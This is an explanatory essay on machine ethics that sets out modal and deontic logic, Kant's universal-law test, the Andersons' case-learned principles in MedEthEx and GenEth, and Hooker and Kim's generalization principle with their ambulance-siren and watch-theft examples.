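# Machine ethics without moral intuitions: deriving ethical principles from formal logic

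## The logic and the Kantian ideas behind the proposals

Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared between computer science and philosophy, try to build machines that can judge actions as right, permissible or wrong and choose accordingly. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, sort the field's methods into top-down ones, where the builders program in a theory of ethics, and bottom-up ones, where the machine learns its ethics from cases. Both usually rely on people's sense of right and wrong from the start. Someone writes down "do not lie" because it seems true, or someone labels a few dozen cases and a program learns a rule that reproduces the labels. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's system for reminding patients to take their medicine learned its rule in this second way, which makes the quality of the rule depend on the quality of the labels.

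A smaller group of researchers wants to derive ethical principles without relying on moral intuitions. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from the observation that people act for reasons, and ask whether an agent's reasons would still be reasons if everyone who had them acted the same way. This tests a formal property, the consistency of the reasons, so it doesn't require a list of wrong acts. The researchers hope that a machine could run the test. Running it requires modal logic to state the test formally and some ideas from Kant, who supplied its best-known version.

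### Possible worlds and obligation

Ordinary propositional logic joins sentences with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and each sentence is simply true or false. Modal logic adds possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, though for the logician it is little more than a point at which every sentence has a truth value. A model contains a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences hold at each, and a relation that links each world to the worlds "accessible" from it, meaning the ones that count as relevant alternatives. Two operators use those links:

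- □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it.
- ◇p is true at a world if p is true at some world accessible from it.

The operators □ and ◇ can be defined in terms of each other, since ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p. In the oldest reading, □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly", but the symbols can also be given other meanings. Hooker and Kim read □p as "it is irrational for the agent to deny p" and ◇p as "the agent can rationally believe p". It helps to check what □ means in each paper before reading the formulas.

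Quantifiers make it possible to write a formula about everyone. ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "there is an x such that". If C(x) stands for "x needs money" and A(x) for "x makes a false promise", then ∀x(C(x) → A(x)) describes a world where everyone who needs money makes a false promise. The question "what if everybody did that?" can be written as a formula in this way. The order of quantifiers matters because "everyone lies to someone" (∀x∃y) is a much weaker claim than "there is someone to whom everyone lies" (∃y∀x).

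Deontic logic is the modal logic of obligation. It replaces □ with O, "it ought to be that", and the accessible worlds become the admissible ones, where people meet all the norms in force. Gabriel Uzquiano's textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* and McNamara (2010), in *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, give the same truth conditions. Op holds if p is true at all admissible worlds, Pp (p is permitted) if p is true at some of them, and Fp (p is forbidden) if p is true at none. P and F can therefore be defined using O, with Pp as ¬O¬p and Fp as O¬p.

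Standard deontic logic rests on two axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

By K, if p ought to be the case, and it ought to be the case that if p then q, then q ought to be the case. By D, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Another rule makes every theorem of logic obligatory, which sounds absurd, since it implies a duty to see to it that it either rains or doesn't. Uzquiano suggests a weaker reading, on which Op means only that p follows from what the norms require. The rule is harmless on that reading because a logical truth follows from anything at all.

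A small model shows how this works. A borrower owes money, due on Friday. There are three worlds:

| World | Borrower repays (r) | Borrower sends a thank-you note (n) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | no |

The norms require repayment but neither require nor forbid notes, so from every world the admissible worlds are w1 and w2. Suppose w3 is the actual world. The formula Or is true there, because r holds at both w1 and w2. The formula On is false, because n fails at w2, but Pn is true, because n holds at w1. F¬r is true, since the borrower repays at both admissible worlds. But r is false at w3, even though Or is true there. So "Op → p" is not a law of deontic logic, because people can break rules, whereas "□p → p" is a law of necessity.

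To check K, let h be "the borrower has the cash on Friday", true at w1 and w2. Both r → h and r hold at every admissible world, so h does too, and Oh follows. To see what D does, suppose the links from w3 are deleted, so that no world is admissible from there. Every sentence then counts as "true at every admissible world", so the borrower ought to repay and ought not to repay, and neither is permitted. Logicians rule this out by requiring at least one admissible world from each world, a condition they call seriality, and D is the axiom that matches it. Standard deontic logic therefore excludes genuine dilemmas, in which someone is under two incompatible obligations, and a moral philosopher who believes in them has to give up D.

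If Friday passes without payment, the borrower should do something else, such as apologise (a). The two obvious ways of formalising "apologise if you haven't repaid" both fail. The formula ¬r → Oa is automatically true wherever the borrower does repay, whatever replaces a. In Uzquiano's example, the conditional obligation to hand over a million dollars if one overslept is true of everybody who got up on time. The other formula, O(¬r → a), is true in the model only because the borrower repays in every admissible world. O(¬r → the borrower burns down the lender's house) is true for the same reason.

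Logicians therefore introduced a separate operator for conditional obligation, written O(A|B) and read "A is obligatory given B". A logic with such an operator is a dyadic deontic logic. The best-known family of these logics ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into admissible and inadmissible. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, state the rule that O(A|B) is true if the best B-worlds are all A-worlds. Suppose the borrower apologises at w3, and neither repays nor apologises at a new world, w4. Suppose also that w1 and w2 rank equal at the top, followed by w3 and then w4. The best world without repayment is w3, where there is an apology and no arson, so O(a|¬r) is true and there is no longer an obligation to burn down the house. Plain Oa is false, because at the best worlds overall there is nothing to apologise for.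 Standard deontic logic does not distinguish w3 from w4, because both are inadmissible. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), the logicians Hansson, van Fraassen and Lewis wanted an ordering of worlds because of problems with duties that, like this one, arise when someone has already broken a duty. Several of the best-known paradoxes of deontic logic also arise from such duties.

### Software that proves and refutes

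Three worlds are easy to check by hand, but quantifiers, nested operators and a dozen premises are not, so researchers use a theorem prover, software that finds or checks formal proofs. The most important one here is Isabelle/HOL, which works in higher-order logic, a language expressive enough for a user to define "true at every admissible world" and build a deontic logic on that definition. The user states a claim and guides the proof interactively, and the software checks each step. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, describe tools that automate much of this work. Sledgehammer passes a claim to external provers that search for a proof, while Nitpick searches for a countermodel, a model in which the claim is false. (The borrower's three worlds are a countermodel to "Op → p".) Countermodel finders get plenty of use because most of the "theorems"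 that people first type into a prover do not hold, as Blanchette and Nipkow (2009) remark in *Nitpick*, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption and occasionally because of a deep flaw. They explain that Nitpick is essentially a finite model finder, so its failure to find a countermodel is encouraging but does not prove the claim.

Three terms from logic come up again and again:

- A set of statements is consistent if no contradiction follows from it; a single model in which they are all true is enough to show this.
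- A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer, yes or no.
- A question is semi-decidable if some program confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

Standard deontic logic without quantifiers is decidable, but ordinary first-order logic is only semi-decidable.

### Kant's test and the false promise

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that morality rests on one principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. The Formula of Universal Law, the version that best suits a logician, requires agents to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. It names an act and its purpose, and some authors add the circumstances.

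Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, what counts is whether one can will a maxim as a law without contradiction, not whether one would like it to be a law. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, warns against reading the formula as the Golden Rule, on which people ask how they would want others to behave. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, explains that the answer can't vary with taste because everyone is supposed to reach the same conclusions about duty.

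Kant's own example is a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it on a promise he knows he will not keep. The test goes like this:

1. State the maxim: "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money."
2. Imagine the universalized world, where everyone who needs money does the same.
3. Work out what happens there. Lenders have seen these promises broken every time, so they stop believing them and laugh at anyone who makes one.
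4. Set the result beside the maxim. The man wills to get money by a promise, and he also wills a world in which that promise gets him nothing. He cannot consistently will both, so the maxim fails and he must not act on it.

None of the steps assumes that lying is wrong, which is why the test appeals to someone who doesn't want to program in moral opinions. Step 3 does need the background fact that people stop trusting a kind of promise that borrowers always break. This is a claim about people, not morality, but the test gives no verdict without it.

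Moral premises can still enter through the definition of rationality. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction and only shows that universal wrongdoing would have consequences nobody would choose. One could answer Mill by defining a rational being as one that opposes bad consequences. Korsgaard rejects that answer as circular, because Kant is trying to show that reason leads to morality, and the definition already builds morality into reason. A formal version of Kant's test must likewise avoid moral assumptions about rational willing.

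### Which contradiction?

Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction in step 4 is. On the logical reading, the act itself becomes impossible. A practice of promising can't survive if everyone abuses it, so the man is trying to conceive a world in which he makes a repayment promise and in which there are no such promises. On the practical reading, which Olson associates with Onora O'Neill and Korsgaard, the act no longer achieves its purpose. People in the universalized world can perhaps still say "I promise", but saying it no longer gets them the money they want. Korsgaard also discusses a third, teleological reading, on which the universalized maxim conflicts with the natural purposes of instincts or kinds of action. She objects that agents may not share those purposes, in which case there is no contradiction in their own will.

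The first two readings give the same result for the false promise, because the promise stops working precisely by ceasing to exist. Promising depends on a convention that people can destroy by abusing it, but killing depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing makes killing impossible. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, so that she can sleep. Everyone could do this, so on the logical reading her maxim contains no contradiction, even though it is obviously monstrous.

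The practical reading offers more grounds for finding a contradiction because it considers the purpose of the act. Korsgaard's example is someone second in line for a job who thinks of murdering the front-runner. If murder were the standard way to get a job, the murderer would be the next victim and could not hold the job. More generally, she argues that to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and nobody is secure in anything where people kill for what they want. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) applies the argument to the sleepless mother, whose own mother might have killed her if all mothers killed loud children.

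*About the Groundwork* objects that employment is itself a convention, so the job case isn't purely natural, and that universal killing for some natural object yields no contradiction on either reading. Korsgaard's point about security seems to cover a natural object too, provided the killer wants to keep it. But she concedes that killing out of revenge or hatred aims at an immediate result, which universal practice doesn't frustrate, and she doubts that anyone will find the required contradiction. The practical reading therefore handles more cases than the logical one, but in the murder cases it yields a contradiction only if the purpose is defined to include security or survival. Anyone formalizing the test has to decide whether to define it that way.

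Kant's two tests offer a possible way out. Some maxims fail because one cannot conceive of them as universal laws without contradiction, as with the false promise. Philosophers call this a contradiction in conception. Other maxims are conceivable as universal laws, but a rational agent cannot will them as such, which is known as a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. Humanity could carry on in a world without help, but the man will some day need help himself, and by willing such a law he would deprive himself of it.

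Korsgaard uses one notion of contradiction for both tests, in which universalizing the maxim thwarts a purpose. In a contradiction in conception, that purpose is the one stated in the maxim. In a contradiction in the will, it is a purpose that any will has simply by being a will, such as pursuing its ends effectively or being free to take up new ones.

The philosopher Paul Dietrichson proposed judging infanticide by the second test. A world of universal killing easily fails it, but Kant ties this test to the broader, "meritorious" duties, like helping others, where the agent has latitude about how much to do and when. The duty not to kill a child allows no such latitude, and the law may enforce it, so Korsgaard insists that killing has to fail the first test. Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, counts killing for convenience among the most important difficulties for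 the formula because the maxim seems to produce only a contradiction in the will. The second test also requires more of a programmer, because someone has to specify which purposes belong to every rational will. Korsgaard suggests effectiveness and freedom but leaves the full list for another occasion.

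## Principles learned from ethicists' judgements, and the case against them

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson doubt that any single-principle theory, including Kant's, can handle conflicting duties. They tried utilitarianism first. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that takes estimates of how much pleasure or displeasure each action would give each person, multiplies each estimate by its likelihood and adds up the results. The arithmetic is easy to program, but the Andersons dropped utilitarianism over problems like its permission to kill one person to save five.

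The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He offered no procedure for resolving conflicts between them beyond consulting one's intuition. The Andersons point out that this lets people excuse almost anything by declaring the most convenient duty the strongest. To prevent this, they collect ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and have a program find a general principle that fits the verdicts.

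There are good arguments for this approach. Ross thought that the convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of science. On this view, condemning an obviously right act counts against a moral theory, just as predicting the wrong reading counts against a physical theory. The Andersons add that people who have thought long about ethics judge dilemmas better than others do. Their approach does not require ethicists to agree about everything. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that people will more readily agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other, and that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. And because the program produces an explicit principle, its users can trace any decision to a clause of that principle and the cases behind it.

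### Four cases and a principle

The 2006 system, MedEthEx, deals with one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets three scores, for nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy, on a scale from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A fully autonomous refusal is informed and free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

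Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases. They took the verdicts from the project's own ethicist and from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

| The patient refuses … | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| a medicine for mild symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
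| chemotherapy offering a few more months, convinced he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
| safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently from depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

The program uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. A positive example is a pair of actions with the better one first, and swapping the two makes a negative example. The program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's and looks for lower bounds on the differences. It starts with bounds so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them until they exclude the negative examples. If the bounds also exclude a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

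Write ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. MedEthEx ended up with four clauses, any one of which makes the first action preferable (bounds that every case meets are left out):

- ΔA ≥ 3
- ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

In English, the learned principle is that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The system derived this principle from ethicists' judgements, without anyone programming it in. The principle fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them.

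No weighted sum of the three duties, with positive weights n, b and a, could have produced the same verdicts. The verdict in the chemotherapy case favours trying again, so 2n + 2b must exceed 2a, and n + b must exceed a. The verdict in the antibiotic case favours accepting, so 3a must exceed 4(n + b). Together these require 3a to exceed 4a, which is impossible. Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses over linear weights partly because weights are too crude to express how the duties interact.

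### Should the machine tell the overseer?

The case that Hooker and Kim use against the Andersons concerns a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine. A patient declines a dose that would only have made the patient more comfortable, and the machine can notify an overseer or not. Neither option causes harm. Notifying secures a small benefit and, on the Andersons' view, violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim score the options like this:

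- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −2, 4). The autonomy difference is above 3, so under the MedEthEx clauses the machine should not notify. The subtraction the other way round, (0, 2, −4), satisfies none of them. The −2 for autonomy is Hooker and Kim's own illustrative figure, since MedEthEx has no autonomy score below −1, but with −1 the difference is still 3 and the answer stays the same. (Hooker and Kim deny that notifying violates autonomy in the first place.)

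The Andersons later built a more general tool, GenEth, which starts with no fixed list of duties and adds duties as an ethicist enters cases. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives the separate principle that GenEth produced for medication reminders. Notifying is preferable if it does better on harm by at least 1, or on benefit by at least 3, or if it does no worse than −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy. Autonomy now ranges only from −1 to +1. With (0, 1, −1) for notifying and (0, −1, 1) for not notifying, the result in the comfort case is the same as before.

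In other cases the two principles differ. In MedEthEx a large enough difference in autonomy settles the matter whatever the benefit, whereas in the reminder system a large enough difference in benefit settles it whatever the loss of autonomy. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes Nao, a small humanoid robot that the Andersons programmed to hand out reminders and e-mail the overseer. It states the robot's principle without the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. So this robot would report a dangerous refusal even if it were as autonomous as the religious patient's, which was decisive in 2006. One can defend the change, since telling a nurse is milder than pressing the patient again, but it is a substantive moral change that came about through the choice of cases and scales.

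### How well the principles match ethicists

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists chose the program's answer on every question. Refused treatment, the domain the Andersons had started with, was the most contested.

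The figure somewhat overstates how well the system did. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the score is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the individual scores range from 75% to 89%. That is still well above what guessing between two actions would give. But the test measures agreement with ethicists, so it can't be used to rebut someone who doubts the ethicists' judgements.

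The method also left large gaps between the cases. For assisted driving, GenEth learned from six cases when a car should take control from its driver. One clause of the resulting principle makes an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, and another if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, the principle therefore counts taking control to hold the lane as preferable to leaving the driver alone, and also the reverse. Anderson and Anderson promise consistency only with the training cases and expect further cases to refine the principle. That is reasonable for a prototype, but before a car is used on the road, somebody has to anticipate cases like the pedestrian.

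### Are ethicists' intuitions any good?

Hooker and Kim object to learning principles from ethicists' intuitions. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, and that experiments show people's moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant cues. They add that professional ethicists do no better than ordinary people, citing a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the review concerns how consistent ethicists' behaviour is with their beliefs, and doesn't cover studies of their intuitions. Hooker and Kim connect the two by supposing that people often act on their intuitions. This is weak support, because an ethicist could judge dilemmas very well and still behave no better than other people.

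Better evidence comes from experiments that Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published in 2012. They gave philosophers and comparison groups the same hypothetical moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and also affected which general principles they later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to pause and consider other versions of a case before answering. The effects did not shrink, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites both studies, along with later ones by other researchers, as evidence that professional ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as those of lay people.

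Those experiments used contested puzzles such as runaway trolleys, while the Andersons train on cases where they believe ethicists agree. An ethicist who wavers over trolleys may still be steady about a competent adult's right to refuse an antibiotic. But four training cases leave little room for error. MedEthEx generated the clause ΔA ≥ 3 to cover the antibiotic case, so a changed verdict there could remove the system's strongest protection for autonomy. Ethicists' intuitions also supply the scores as well as the verdicts, and agreement on scores is harder to establish. An ethicist who accepts that a refusal should stand might still hesitate between +1 and +2.

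Hooker and Kim also argue from the purpose of machine ethics. Engineers build self-driving cars because human error causes accidents, so it would be odd to give the cars fallible human intuitions. The analogy is loose, since a driver who looks away from the road may still have correct views about right and wrong.

Hooker and Kim's complaint about disagreement has more force. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding where ethicists are divided, but a machine already at work may have to act, and doing nothing is also a choice. If a reminder system stays silent because ethicists disagree, the overseer remains uninformed. The Andersons can partly answer this, since MedEthEx was only an adviser, designed to pass hard cases to its human user, and they think it unwise to let autonomous systems operate in a domain without consensus. This answer covers disagreements people can foresee, but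 not unforeseen dilemmas. It is also hard to square with the hope, which Hooker and Kim attribute to the Andersons, that machine ethics will resolve dilemmas that human ethicists could not.

### The manager and the ten thousand shareholders

Hooker and Kim imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager accused of a fraud she didn't commit. She goes to prison, the media are satisfied and the share price rises. If ten thousand people gain one unit of benefit each, they argue, the Andersons must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. With only one shareholder, −2 is enough. It is absurd for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

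The objection would work against Jeremy, which adds up benefits across people, but not against the learned principle as stated. The principle's clauses compare each duty with its own threshold and never add one duty to another, so once the autonomy difference reaches 3, no amount of benefit on the other side matters. Utilitarian critics have made a similar mistake. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a paper arguing that machines should eventually serve expected welfare alone, explains the Andersons' reminder system by totalling each triple and picking the larger total. In the antibiotic case, that method favours trying again by 3 to −2, the opposite of the verdict the program learned from.

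Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected earlier, in the score for each duty, along with the intensity and duration of the effect. On a scale that stops at 2, ten thousand shareholders could raise the beneficence score from 1 to 2 at most. GenEth can lengthen a scale when an ethicist needs finer distinctions, but the method does not require the autonomy score to keep pace with the number of people.

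Hooker and Kim's objection still has some merit. The medication principle from GenEth makes a benefit difference of 3 sufficient by itself, and anyone who applied it mechanically to the company would send the manager to prison. The Andersons don't propose this; they would ask ethicists about cases of that kind and learn a new principle. But then the manager's protection would depend on which clauses the training happened to produce. A triple also has one entry for autonomy and one for benefit, with no record of whose they are. Hooker and Kim observe that this makes no difference with a single patient, because the person who benefits is also the person whose wishes are at stake. In the company case, though, the scores can't show that the manager gains nothing from her imprisonment.

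### Learning from the public, and from "is" to "ought"

The Andersons consult ethicists, whereas Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, learned from a large collection of ordinary people's verdicts on everyday situations. Users soon got prejudiced answers from it. Kim and colleagues discuss a cruder case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist and misogynistic language from people on Twitter. They attribute such failures to a logical mistake as well as bad data. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so it doesn't follow from people behaving in racist ways that they should. Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid, but that premise needs a justification.

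The objection's force against the Andersons depends on how one describes their data. If the data are statements such as "It is right to accept this refusal", they are already moral, and a principle that generalises from them does not derive an "ought" from an "is". If they are descriptions such as "Ethicists judge it right to accept this refusal", deriving a principle from them requires the further premise that ethicists are usually right about such cases. The Andersons believe this, so the dispute is again about how reliable ethicists are. For Delphi, the corresponding premise is that the public is usually right, which is harder to believe.

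Defenders of learned ethics can reply that people can criticise and revise what a machine has learned. The Andersons take their method from John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare principles with judgements about cases and revise either to fit the other. GenEth automates part of this process. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist must withdraw a verdict or identify a difference between the cases. Kim and colleagues accept that bottom-up learning need not commit the fallacy, provided that ethical principles validate the learned norms. But they argue that deriving those principles from the same learning is viciously circular.

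"Viciously" seems too strong, because a firm judgement about one case can expose a mistake about another. But this kind of checking can't expose a mistake that all the judges share. For example, Anderson and colleagues mention that health care has only recently moved away from a paternalistic model in which the doctor knew best. Ethicists raised on that model might well have told MedEthEx to keep pressing the religious patient, and the program would have found a consistent principle to match their judgements. Calling that principle mistaken, and not just out of date, requires an argument that doesn't rest on the current consensus.

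## Principles from the coherence of an agent's reasons: Hooker and Kim

Hooker and Kim try to build such an argument from the idea of acting for a reason. Anyone who acts has reasons, and reasons can explain something only if they are coherent. Hooker and Kim try to show that the reasons behind a wrong act are always incoherent.

### From having reasons to choosing for everyone

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, begins by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. A hiccup is mere behaviour. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because it can be explained by the person's reasons as well as by physical causes. The person finds hiccups annoying and has heard that holding one's breath cures them. These reasons don't have to be good, but they have to be coherent enough to explain why the person did it. On this "dual standpoint" theory, the same behaviour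 can be seen both as an effect of causes and as the outcome of reasoning. A person can therefore count as an agent even if chemistry determines everything they do, so Hooker can set aside the problem of free will.

The derivation then goes like this:

1. An action is behaviour that the agent has reasons for.
2. A decision to act is therefore conditional: if these reasons apply, do this. With C(a) for the reasons as they apply to agent a, and A(a) for the act, the decision has the form C(a) ⇒ A(a). Hooker and Kim call this an action plan.
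3. Whether reasons justify an act doesn't depend on who has them. Hooker and Kim call this the universality of reason.
4. An agent who takes C to justify A must therefore take it to justify A for anyone to whom C applies. To choose for oneself is to choose for everyone.
5. If the reasons would no longer hold once everyone made that choice, the agent is both adopting the plan and rejecting it.

The arrow ⇒ means that the agent regards C as sufficient reason for A and each condition in C as necessary, so it is different from the "if … then" of ordinary logic. An action plan resembles Kant's maxim, except that its conditions include the purpose of the act ("I would like a new watch"). Hooker avoids the word "maxim" because it is unidiomatic in English and brings in Kantian ideas that the argument doesn't need.

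Suppose someone lies because it is convenient to deceive people. By step 4, the liar decides that everyone should lie whenever deception is convenient. But then lying would deceive no one, because nobody would believe the lies. The argument only requires the liar's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that other people start lying too, and doesn't predict that they will.

Step 4 is the questionable step. A driver who takes a side road because it is quiet can agree that any other driver would be justified in taking it, without deciding that they should all take it at once. Reasons that justify an act for each person may not justify everyone doing it together, and the universality of reason seems to establish only the individual justification.

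Hooker also concludes that all actions are ethical, because incoherent reasons can't explain behaviour, and behaviour that no reasons explain isn't action. On this view a thief, strictly speaking, doesn't act. This is hard to believe, because "she wanted a watch and nobody was looking" explains a theft, and by Hooker's own standard the reasons needn't be good ones. A more modest conclusion would be that the thief can't consistently approve of everyone's acting on her reasons. That is enough for the first of the three principles below, but Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim to explain why one may stop a wrongdoer.

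### The machine's reasons or the programmer's

Programmers already write rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", so action plans suit machines well. It is less clear that a machine has reasons. In 2018 Hooker and Kim treated the human programmer as the agent. The machines they considered were autonomous only in the sense of running without constant human control, so they asked whether a programmer could ethically give a machine a particular rule.

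Hooker and Kim went further in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), a reworking of Hooker's preprint. They point out that nothing in the derivation mentions human beings, so the principles bind any machine that can form action plans and give coherent reasons for them, just as they bind a person. Until such machines exist, the principles apply to the designer. The standard for a machine is high, since Hooker and Kim regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it. The robot would also have to produce reasons and check them by working out what would happen if everyone acted on them.

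Hooker imagines a household robot that neglects the dishes and, when its owner asks why, explains that its joints are rusting and the mechanic told it to avoid water. An owner who routinely has such conversations can rationally regard the robot as an agent, even while knowing exactly how its program works. The owner and the robot then have obligations to each other. Hooker thinks the owner may not throw the robot away just because a newer one is more appealing, since that would interfere with all the robot's plans.

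Universalizing a reason takes less imagination for some agents than for others. A human driver who considers misusing a siren has to imagine a world in which every other driver does the same. A designer who considers programming that misuse into software that runs every ambulance in a city has much less to imagine, because the software would create nearly that world.

### Why a plan must be as general as the reasons behind it

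An ambulance driver is late for an appointment with the boss. Traffic is heavy, so the driver turns on the siren and lights, although there is no patient. The driver might describe the plan like this:

- I am late for an appointment with my boss.
- The traffic will make me late unless I use the siren and lights.
- I can get away with using them when there is no emergency.
- Therefore I will use them.

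These circumstances rarely coincide. If every ambulance driver in exactly this position used the siren, hardly anyone would notice, and the driver could still get away with it. So the plan seems to pass the test of "what if everybody did that?"

Hooker and Kim reply that these are probably not the driver's real reasons. Suppose the driver is late to pick up the children from day care on another day because the engine wouldn't start. If the driver would use the siren then too, or has no particular reason not to, the boss and the traffic were incidental. The real plan is "if it is really important to be on time, and I will be late without the siren, and I can get away with it, I will use the siren." If all ambulance drivers followed that plan, the city would start monitoring them, and they could no longer get away with it.

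Hooker and Kim therefore require an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. C′ is the narrower set of conditions, so if the broader reasons in C are enough for the agent, a version with extra details does not count.

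A programmer can use the same trick. In Hooker and Kim's 2019 example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each hour of the day, such as taking a non-emergency patient from X to Y between 9 and 10 am by route Z, with the siren on. Each instruction passes the test on its own because it so seldom applies. But the designer's reason is always that the siren saves time, so the plan to test is the general one of using the siren to save time. If ambulances always did this, other drivers would ignore the sirens and no time would be saved. Hooker and Kim would test a neural network similarly, by asking what would happen if all ambulances followed its output. They admit that this could be hard to find out, since it is hard to see what the network will do.

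The rule guards against people who misdescribe their reasons, but not against people whose reasons really are narrow. If a driver is terrified of the boss and would never use the siren for anyone else, the first plan is already maximal, and it is generalizable. The generalization principle therefore allows this driver a plan that it would forbid to a driver with a more ordinary psychology, though the principles about autonomy and utility might still condemn it. Finding the maximal plan is also left to people, as Hooker and Kim acknowledge. It requires asking what the agent would do in other circumstances, which is a question about psychology rather than logic, though answering it doesn't call for a moral intuition.

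### The generalization principle

As before, □p means that the agent is rationally constrained to believe p, and ◇p that the agent can rationally believe it. Hooker and Kim add P(p), which means that it is physically possible for p to be true. Any generalizable plan, with reasons C and act A, has to make this formula true:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

In words, the agent can rationally believe it is possible that the reasons apply, the agent performs the act, and everyone has the same plan, all at once.

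Requiring only the last part would not be enough. Everyone could have the plan "if I can get away with stealing a watch, I will steal one". If shops locked up all their watches, the condition would never apply, and everyone could keep the plan without stealing anything. Putting C(a) and A(a) into the same formula requires a world in which the agent does get away with the theft while everyone else has the same plan.

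Hooker and Kim work through exactly this case. A customer finds watches in an open display, with no guards or cameras, and steals one. Write C₁ for "would like a new watch", C₂ for "can get away with stealing one" and A₁ for "will steal one". The plan passes only if

◇P(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) ∧ ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x)))

Many other customers would like a new watch and could take one. If they all did, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, so C₂(a) would be false. The customer can't rationally believe otherwise, so the plan fails. This is a practical contradiction, as in the earlier discussion of Kant, because stealing is still conceivable in the universalized world but the thief's reasons no longer hold there. As with the false promise, the verdict depends on a background fact, here about how shopkeepers respond to theft.

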